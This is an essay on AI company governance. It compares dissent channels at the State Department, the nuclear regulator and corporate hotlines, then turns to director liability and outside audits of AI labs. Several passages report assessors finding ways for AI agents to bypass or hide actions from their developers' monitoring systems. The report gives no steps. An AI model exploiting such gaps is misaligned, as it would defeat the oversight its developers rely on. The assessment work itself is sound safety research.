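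Thomson argued that many officials who doubted the Vietnam War had stayed in government, and that their colleagues had "domesticated" them. His main example was George Ball, an under secretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They periodically asked him to make his case, then escalated the war anyway. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had given his view a full hearing. Thomson's own boss called him his "favorite dove", and President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

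The arrangement lasted because it let Ball keep his place and his colleagues keep a clear conscience. It probably also made his objections easier to discount. If his colleagues expected him to oppose the next bombing plan, they would learn little about that plan from his opposition. If the war's keenest supporter had opposed the plan, they would have wanted to know why.

Thomson called a related problem the "effectiveness trap". An official would lose influence by fighting every decision, so he lets one go in order to be heard on the next, and may well let that one go too. The trap also discourages resignation, because someone who leaves can no longer prevent even a few bad things. A safety researcher who wants a say in the next model launch faces the same temptation.

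The government also used its doubters to placate critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

This is one participant's recollection, with nothing to compare it to. Thomson conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Dissent that slows a bad decision without stopping it can seem to the people involved to have had no effect.

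### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested something close to Ball's situation in the laboratory. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, small groups discussed a problem on which one member took an unpopular view. In some groups that member sincerely disagreed, while in others the experimenters had openly assigned the member to play devil's advocate.

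The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate really held the view the experimenters had told her to argue, which was roughly Ball's situation. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt that they had dealt with the other side and could stop worrying about it.

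The experiments were short, nobody's career depended on them, and they measured how people thought rather than whether an organisation made a better decision. An appointed critic also seems to be better than no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied only on an expert's recommendation. An AI developer that assigns someone to argue against each launch therefore probably gains something, but it would be a mistake to treat that person as a substitute for an engineer who thinks the launch is dangerous.

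### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what happens after someone files a concern.

| Measure | If the channel corrects errors | If it only relieves pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Well-founded concerns often change something important | Decisions stand, or only details change |
| Reasons given | Replies address the argument | Replies thank the employee and restate the policy |
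| Time to reply | Before the decision is hard to reverse | Often afterwards |
| Later careers | Reporters do about as well as similar colleagues | Reporters keep their jobs but may lose influence |
| Repeat use | People return with new concerns, even after losing | Most give up, while a few known critics keep objecting |
| Disclosures outside | Fewer, because the company fixed the problem | Fewer at first, then more from people who tried the channel |

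Changed decisions, reasons and timing are the best evidence for telling the two hypotheses apart. What happens to dissenters' careers is harder to interpret. Ball's colleagues treated him warmly, but kind treatment doesn't show that anyone listened. Punishment doesn't fit either hypothesis well, because a channel that harms the people who use it will soon stop collecting information or calming anyone. Punishment suggests a third possibility, that the channel helps managers identify their critics.

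A fall in outside disclosures is the most misleading measure, because at first both hypotheses predict it.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971 and 1972, partly in response to Vietnam. Berndt and Holzer write in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that Under Secretary George Ball's opposition to the war had been the worst-kept secret in the department. The leadership also wanted to keep dissent from leaking. *Stifling Dissent*, a study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, notes that leaks were increasing at the time. William Macomber, a senior official, defended the right to dissent but added that "we want to keep it in the house".

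American employees of the State Department can send a message about policy directly to the Secretary of State's planning staff. Supervisors cannot stop or alter it (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2011). The planning staff have two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, 2017). The rules forbid reprisals. The 1998 rules excluded contractors (State Department, 1998).

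The State Department's Dissent Channel doesn't require anyone to decide whether a dissenter is right. In 1971, the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that the draft procedures didn't require the department to act on a dissent. The department later put an office in charge of replying. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) calls this kind of system a reporting mechanism because it makes leaders aware of a disagreement without settling it.

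State Department staff seldom use the Dissent Channel. The department's retired files hold 404 messages, and Berndt and Holzer put the average at almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so nine messages a year would be roughly one for every 2,800 employees. Berndt and Holzer point out that most dissent at the department happens in memos and meetings, so the low number needn't mean that other staff were afraid to disagree. At a panel discussion covered in Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023), Holzer also said she was impressed by the conversations about Israel and Gaza that colleagues had organised themselves.

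Observers disagree about how much the messages achieve. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public ones that they "may rarely impact foreign policy". Messages against the Iraq war, President Obama's Syria policy and President Trump's first travel ban do not appear to have changed those policies, but some people credit a 1992 message on Bosnia with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement three years later. Berndt and Holzer argue that messages do have an impact, because they enter policy discussions, shift timelines and influence how leaders later think about a problem. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know the files well but have reason to defend the channel. They don't say what share of messages changed a decision.

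The dissent messages that became public are probably a poor sample. People leak dissent about the fiercest controversies, where a president has already committed to a position and is least likely to change it. A message that quietly improved a visa rule would stay classified.

The replies to dissent memos better fit the hypothesis that the channel only defuses pressure. POGO found that they often don't address the merits of the dissent. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, did not recall getting a formal response. He heard long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

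Some dissenters were also punished for speaking up. Thomas Boyatt filed a dissent over Cyprus in 1974 and lost his post as director of Cypriot affairs within days, according to an article by the journalist Kai Bird for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. He waited five months for a reply, which only acknowledged receipt. His career recovered after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger left. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose her. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and she was reprimanded but kept her job.

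Much depends on who reads the messages. Antony Blinken, Secretary of State from 2021, said that he read and answered every one. In early 2025, more than 700 officials signed a message urging his successor, Marco Rubio, to stop dismantling the US Agency for International Development (The Bulwark, *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*). The regulations still entitled them to a reply and protection from retaliation. One signatory told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary had publicly denied the message existed. Another was proud of the message, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The journal says it prompted congressional inquiries, but the government dismantled the agency anyway.

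### The nuclear regulator's programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US civilian nuclear power, goes much further than the State Department. It created its Differing Professional Opinions programme in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Under an NRC directive, employees and contractors can use the programme if they disagree with an established technical, legal or policy position.

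In the process POGO describes, the employee first tries to settle the matter informally, or explains why she hasn't. The programme's manager then sets up a panel of at least three people, if feasible from outside the chain of command of anyone involved. One of them is supposed to come from a list the employee provides. Everyone signs a summary of the issues, and the panel reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior manager decides what to do. An employee who loses can appeal to the executive director for operations, and can ask the NRC to publish the file with or without her name.

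Since 2006, staff have also had a non-concurrence process for decisions that are not yet final. They used it almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with a little over three times a year for the older programme. According to NRC (2014), the agency makes hundreds if not thousands of decisions a year, so staff formally contest only a small fraction of them.

The programme does correct some errors. In 2019 an employee objected to how the NRC handled an issue about reactor fuel. The agency first rejected his dissent, but after he appealed, it clarified its policies and processes, and the executive director thanked him for "several important changes". POGO says that changed or clarified policies are not uncommon results, though it gives no overall rate.

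Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. The people who filed them seemed not to mind the delay, since 89% of those who answered a 2013 survey thought the panel's review was timely.

They minded the personal consequences much more. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had used the programme reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said it had led to a worse performance rating. Only about three opinions were filed a year, so the 2016 survey can't have reached many people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also measure perceived consequences. But a regional director wrote in 2017 that senior executives had compared these filings to "nuclear bombs", which suggests the respondents weren't imagining the hostility.

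Raymond Gallucci, a scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), filed three differing opinions and said the agency kept him off projects on which he was its leading expert. His case shows why repeated use of a channel doesn't prove that employees think it works. He may have kept filing because he thought the process worked, or because he cared enough to use it despite the consequences.

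The NRC evidence therefore supports part of the correction hypothesis, but not the expectation that people who use a channel that fixes errors will also be treated well. Agency staff can resent an expert for making an argument even when the agency accepts it.

Even a regulator worries about the delay that dissent can cause. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) was an NRC review meant to improve both processes. POGO reports that the review recommended letting decision-makers use smaller panels, or none where they thought a fuller review unnecessary. According to an NRC report on a later law, Congress told the agency to keep a dissent's effect on its schedules proportionate to the safety issue. The agency announced further changes in 2026. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that debating these disagreements leads to better and more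 rigorous decisions (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026).

### Two million hotline reports

Companies provide far more data. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The reports came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's reporting service, and covered 2004 to 2017, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine.

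Companies whose staff used internal whistleblowing systems more had fewer legal problems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years. Welch told the FCPA Compliance Report that more active use also went with fewer reports to outside regulators.

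The favourable reading is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Stubben and Welch (2018) took this view in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* and argued that more reports don't necessarily mean a company has more problems.

But the pressure-relief hypothesis predicts much the same figures. If a hotline calms people who would otherwise have sued or called a regulator, lawsuits and outside reports will fall even if the company fixes nothing. Fines may fall too, because regulators rely partly on tips. Good management could also explain the study's results, since a well-run company might attract more internal reports and fewer lawsuits. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the thefts, harassment and accounting fraud became rarer.

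### Two companies with 40 reports each

A hypothetical example shows how little a count of reports reveals. Two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have the same number of staff. In one year, 40 people at each company each file one safety concern. Both companies announce that they received and reviewed 40 concerns. Two years later, independent experts examine the files.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
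| Concerns filed | 40 | 40 |
| Concerns the experts consider well founded | 15 | 14 |
| Well-founded concerns that changed a decision | 12 | 2 |
| Replies that addressed the argument | 36 | 9 |
| Replies sent before the decision took effect | 33 | 11 |
| Reporters who filed another concern | 10 | 1 |
| Reporters who left within two years | 4 | 13 |
| Reporters who went to a regulator or journalist | 1 | 6 |

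Alder acted on 80% of the well-founded concerns and Birch on about 14%. An outsider or a new employee could not tell from the companies' announcements which one was more likely to act on such a concern.

The trend wouldn't help either. Suppose both counts fall to 25 the next year, at Alder because managers have learned to fix problems in meetings, and at Birch because people have stopped bothering to raise concerns. Executives at either company could present the fall as progress, and some would be tempted to. According to a NAVEX article on the hotline research, many leadership teams told the researchers that their goal was zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling anyone that the system exists.

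The better measures can also mislead. Without the experts, Birch could defend its record by saying that its managers had settled all the good objections informally and only weak ones reached the channel. Alder could inflate its record by accepting trivial requests and rejecting important ones. Departures mean little unless they are compared with normal turnover. If a quarter of all Birch's staff leave within two years, ten of the 40 reporters would probably have left anyway, so 13 departures is only slightly worse than normal.

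A developer could publish most of these figures without revealing a model's design or anyone's name. With so few cases, it might have to combine figures from several years to protect the people who reported.

### How far the comparisons carry over

AI developers differ from all three examples, but in different ways.

AI developers most resemble the State Department when staff disagree about strategy. Deciding whether to keep training more capable models, like deciding whether to continue a war, requires judgement about competitors, politics and uncertain dangers. In both cases the leaders have usually committed themselves publicly before the dissent arrives. Thomson thought that officials became harder to persuade with each decision they took part in, because changing their minds meant admitting that the earlier decisions were wrong. An AI executive who has raised billions of dollars for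 a plan has a similar reason to resist dissent, as well as a financial one. Unlike an AI executive, however, a president can tell dissenting diplomats that voters elected him to set policy.

The NRC is the better comparison for disputes about test results, monitoring and safeguards, where experts can examine the same evidence and reach a conclusion. However, it has no product to sell and can often spend 200 days on a question, while an AI developer may have nine days before a launch. A panel that took even a tenth of the NRC's time would finish too late unless the developer delayed the launch.

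According to POGO, a NASA rule usually puts a contested decision on hold while the dispute continues. Managers can proceed anyway if they acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. An AI developer could adopt the rule for severe dangers only, so that a minor complaint wouldn't stop a launch. This would slow the company somewhat, but it would give executives a reason to read the objection before the launch.

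Stubben and Welch's study is the closest match to AI developers in commercial pressure, but less close in what employees report. An investigator can usually establish whether someone stole equipment, and the company gains by stopping the theft. A warning about a dangerous model is harder to verify, and the company may lose its lead by acting on it. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

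Internal Auditor quotes the researchers as finding that companies with rapid growth, weaker governance and weaker internal controls are less likely to use their reporting systems actively. AI developers are growing extremely fast, and if the pattern holds for them, their channels will tend to be used least when the companies most need to hear from their staff.

### One channel can do both

The same dissent message can help correct one part of an institution and only relieve pressure in another. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist at the State Department, used the Dissent Channel to propose better vetting of visa applicants. The department's leaders expressed some appreciation but did not engage with his main concerns. The bureau responsible for diplomatic security was more receptive and used some of his recommendations in talks with the National Security Council.

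OpenAI's process for safety concerns handles missing facts better than disputed judgements, so it may correct errors of fact but only relieve pressure over errors of judgement. An employee who disputes a judgement would have a better chance with a panel like the NRC's, which considers whether the decision was sound.

Public agreement from leaders can also be read both ways. When executives at OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' petition in July 2026, they may have been sincerely persuaded, or they may have been making dissenters feel welcome, as Ball's colleagues did. Their endorsement is weak evidence for either view because it required little of the companies. The monitoring e-mails at OpenAI are more informative. Executives gave the two employees the release schedule as a reason but, by the employees' account, changed nothing.

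Defusing pressure isn't always bad. If a hearing persuades a good safety researcher to stay for another year, she may catch an error nobody else would have noticed. But the same hearing does harm if it persuades her to wait quietly while the company does something irreversible. She can make that less likely by deciding, when she files her concern, what answer would satisfy her and by what date. Ball's colleagues could keep inviting him to object because he hadn't committed to doing anything else after any particular refusal.

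## Who answers for a warning that was overruled?

If an employee warns that a model is dangerous, is overruled, and turns out to be right, often nobody clearly answers for the decision, because her warning passed through several people and each can truthfully say that someone else decided. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is a well-documented example of an overruled warning. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F because the boosters' rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it over the engineers' objections. *Challenger* launched the next day, and its seven astronauts died. A presidential commission later found that the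 officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or that the engineers still opposed the launch.

### From the manager to the attorney general

The warning from the hypothetical engineer who found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring could be lost in the same way. Suppose the monitoring misses a product that carries 8% of the model's traffic. Her manager should find out whether the gap is real and whether his team can close it before the launch. If it can't, he should pass on her message as she wrote it and tell her who will decide. But he might just mention "a small coverage issue" to the launch lead, who then lists monitoring as "complete, minor items open" on a slide for the executives. Nobody has exactly lied, but the slide leaves out the unmonitored product.

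OpenAI's Compliance team should find out what the decision makers actually read and keep a list of those documents. Because the team doesn't judge whether a decision was correct, its conclusion can later make it unclear who was responsible. If a launch goes badly, the executive can truthfully say that Compliance reviewed the concern and closed it, and Compliance can just as truthfully say that the launch was a business decision. Compliance could prevent this by writing in its closing note who made the decision and that the team did not assess whether it was correct.

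An executive who overrules an engineer's warning should know her best argument, and should write down why he rejected it and what evidence would change his mind. His responsibility can disappear if a group makes the decision or he delegates it. OpenAI's chief executive may delegate the final decision on a release. The press report about the 2026 monitoring e-mails doesn't name the executives who answered them.

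The board committee needs to know which objections the executives overruled. The directors learn almost nothing from a quarterly count of concerns, which may also arrive after the launch. If the executives' summary leaves out an engineer's objection, the directors can say that nobody told them. The committee's minutes should record what the directors asked and what answer they got.

An outside authority usually knows only what someone reports to it. It should at least record the report and say whether it intends to act. But California's Attorney General, for example, has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and each agency can decide that the danger is another agency's responsibility.

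A single page that stayed with the launch papers until they reached the committee could close most of these gaps. It would contain the warning in the engineer's own words, the name of the person who rejected it, and their reasons. The company's lawyers might well object, because it could be very useful to somebody suing the directors.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties. The main precedent is *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called a claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation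 law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Plaintiffs must show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the problems it revealed. Plaintiffs must also prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

The plaintiffs are shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. Before they can proceed, they usually have to show that at least half the board could not judge the claim impartially, for example because those directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its product hurt.

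Such claims nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and held that complying with government food rules did not amount to board oversight.

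In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. She let shareholders proceed on both grounds. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no way for employees' safety complaints to reach it, and that after the first crash the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million, and the company agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

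A shareholder who sued the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to show that they had no reporting system, since both boards have a safety committee. The shareholder would probably have to show that the directors ignored a warning, so much would depend on whether the warning reached them. The directors could say they never knew about the engineer's concern if Compliance closed it without telling the board, but not if her objection was in the committee's papers.

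Directors who read a warning, question the executives and decide in good faith to go ahead have probably met their legal duty, even if the model later causes a disaster. In 2023 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against McDonald's directors over sexual harassment at the company because they had responded to the warning signs. Directors who receive a warning and do nothing face a much greater risk of liability. A written record therefore helps or hurts directors depending on how they responded to the warning.

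Shareholders can often inspect a company's records before they sue, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited these inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders would find it much harder to get a warning that an engineer had posted only on Slack.

Some executives may therefore be tempted to keep bad news from the board. An earlier ruling in the McDonald's case discourages this by holding that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors. A head of safety who withheld the engineer's warning in bad faith could be personally liable to the company.

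Successful oversight claims usually concern broken laws, which is the most important limit for AI developers. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ignoring business risks, even severe ones. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued the company's directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not tied the poor cybersecurity to a violation of law. The engineer's monitoring gap might support a claim if it breached the framework that California can enforce, but a reckless training run that broke no law probably wouldn't.

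### What public benefit status and the Trust change

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against profit, so they can justify heeding a warning even if the delay loses money. This duty helps the public much less when directors ignore a warning, because Delaware law gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against them. The law also protects any balance that informed and disinterested directors choose, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

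Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed many more people to bring such a case, possibly including some of its own researchers, though nobody appears to have tried.

The directors of OpenAI's business have a stricter instruction to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of allowing the company's restructuring in October 2025. A director who accepted a safety risk to protect revenue would seem to break that condition. But the attorney general would need evidence of how the directors reasoned, and minutes often record only what they decided.

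Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act faster than a court. If a director elected by the Trust dismissed a serious warning, the trustees could remove that director without proving bad faith. However, directors owe their legal duties to the company rather than to the Trust, and nobody has tested what happens when the interests of the two conflict.

It is also unclear who would answer if the trustees heard the warning and did nothing. In its 2023 account of the Trust, Anthropic said that the company and some groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. It did not say that employees or the public could.

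### Whom can an outside assessor tell?

An embedded assessor who discovered the monitoring gap would be harder to ignore than the engineer, but would have the same problem if the company didn't act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such assessment, in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day, but METR's public report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw.

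Charnock and colleagues recommend creating an escalation channel for assessors. Assessors would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government body. The paper does not specify how serious a concern must be before it moves to the next level, and assessors and companies are likely to argue mainly about that threshold.

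At Anthropic, the senior employee would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, so assessors, like staff, might have to report a bad decision to the person who made it. The paper acknowledges that such an employee may have reasons to play down awkward findings, and that companies may resist escalation to government as long as assessments are voluntary. As a backstop, it proposes that individual assessors who report serious risks to the authorities be protected from retaliation by the developer and by their own organisation.

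For now, an assessor's main alternative is to tell the public. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Assessors on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

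A separate METR project, which began before these terms, shows how much redaction can matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. His point is fair, because faster development by others would worsen the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

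In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic also seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Dramatic acceleration can make Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply. Anthropic promised its own analysis. METR can publish its disagreement, but it cannot appeal to anyone for a ruling.

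OpenAI has usually allowed assessors to say less. In June 2026, METR needed approval from the company's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were better, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) could state that, beyond the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

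From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they could not disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The company said the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards.

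The agreements OpenAI signed in November still make it hard for an assessor to pass on an employee's warning. Apollo Research can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If the engineer told Apollo that her launch broke the Preparedness Framework, Apollo might be unable to publish her claim and might not be assigned to investigate it.

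Assessors also need the company to invite them back. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the participating companies. A reader commenting on the report cited a footnote saying companies could leave the process silently at any time. Assessors who work on these terms have a reason to be tactful when a company is slow to act.

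In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the administration said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027.

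Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and doesn't say what auditors must test. If a committee ignores an auditor, the accord gives the auditor no one else to take the problem to. The accord could still have some indirect legal force, because once an auditor's report reaches the committee, the directors can no longer say they didn't know about the problem, and a shareholder may be able to obtain the report.

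### Who holds dissenters and reviewers to account?

Employees and assessors who want to stop a launch can be wrong too, and the most powerful of them answer to very few people. Curi reports that policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that alternate between opposing and supporting regulation. A source close to the administration blamed OpenAI's researchers for weakening its leadership on policy. A company's deals with the government may now have to satisfy its top scientists, whom neither voters nor shareholders chose. A top scientist who pushes her company into a bad policy can leave for a rival and let others deal with the consequences.

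The researchers may understand the technology better than almost anyone, which is a good reason to listen to them but not to let them decide. The philosopher David Estlund put the objection this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A researcher may be the best person to estimate that a training run has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, but her skill at training models doesn't entitle her to decide for other people whether to risk their lives for faster medical research.

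The same objection applies to executives, since nobody elected Altman or Amodei either. Expertise therefore entitles researchers and executives to be heard but not to veto decisions, which is an argument for giving the largest decisions to a government. Until a government takes them, a researcher may still refuse to work on a model she thinks is reckless. Her refusal can amount to a veto if nobody can replace her, but she is only withholding her own labour, which is different from falsifying a test to stop her colleagues' work.

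Formal reviewers are different because a company may deliberately give them a veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release because the company and two attorneys general agreed that it could. Unlike a famous scientist's threat to resign, the committee's power comes from published rules, covers only safety and security, and is held by people who can be replaced.

Reviewers also make mistakes. thezvi says that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research much. Ryan Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Outside reviewers can be a security risk too. METR reports on its *Updates* page that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

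Some critics reject the reviewers' work altogether. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Administration officials distrusted reviewers' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI. Reviewers should disclose such ties, as they would a financial interest. Greenblatt, for example, had campaigned against models with hidden reasoning before he helped METR investigate OpenAI. But the ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and OpenAI fixed flaws that METR and Redwood had found.

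Judging reviewers only by whether disaster followed would be unfair. Suppose a reviewer objects to ten launches because she thinks each has a 20% chance of a serious failure, and the company proceeds with all ten. Two failures would match her estimates, even though an executive could complain that she was wrong eight times. If the company proceeds with 30 such launches and none fails, she was almost certainly too pessimistic, because that would happen only about 0.1% of the time if her estimates were right and the launches were independent. Nobody can make this comparison unless she wrote down her estimates in advance.

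A reviewer with the power to delay a launch should record what would be lost by waiting. Investigators will find her name if she wrongly approves a dangerous model, but no one will ever identify the patients whom a wrongly delayed model might have helped. If she overreaches, for example by using a review of biological risks to hold up a model whose politics she dislikes, she should answer to the board committee rather than to the executive whose launch she blocked.
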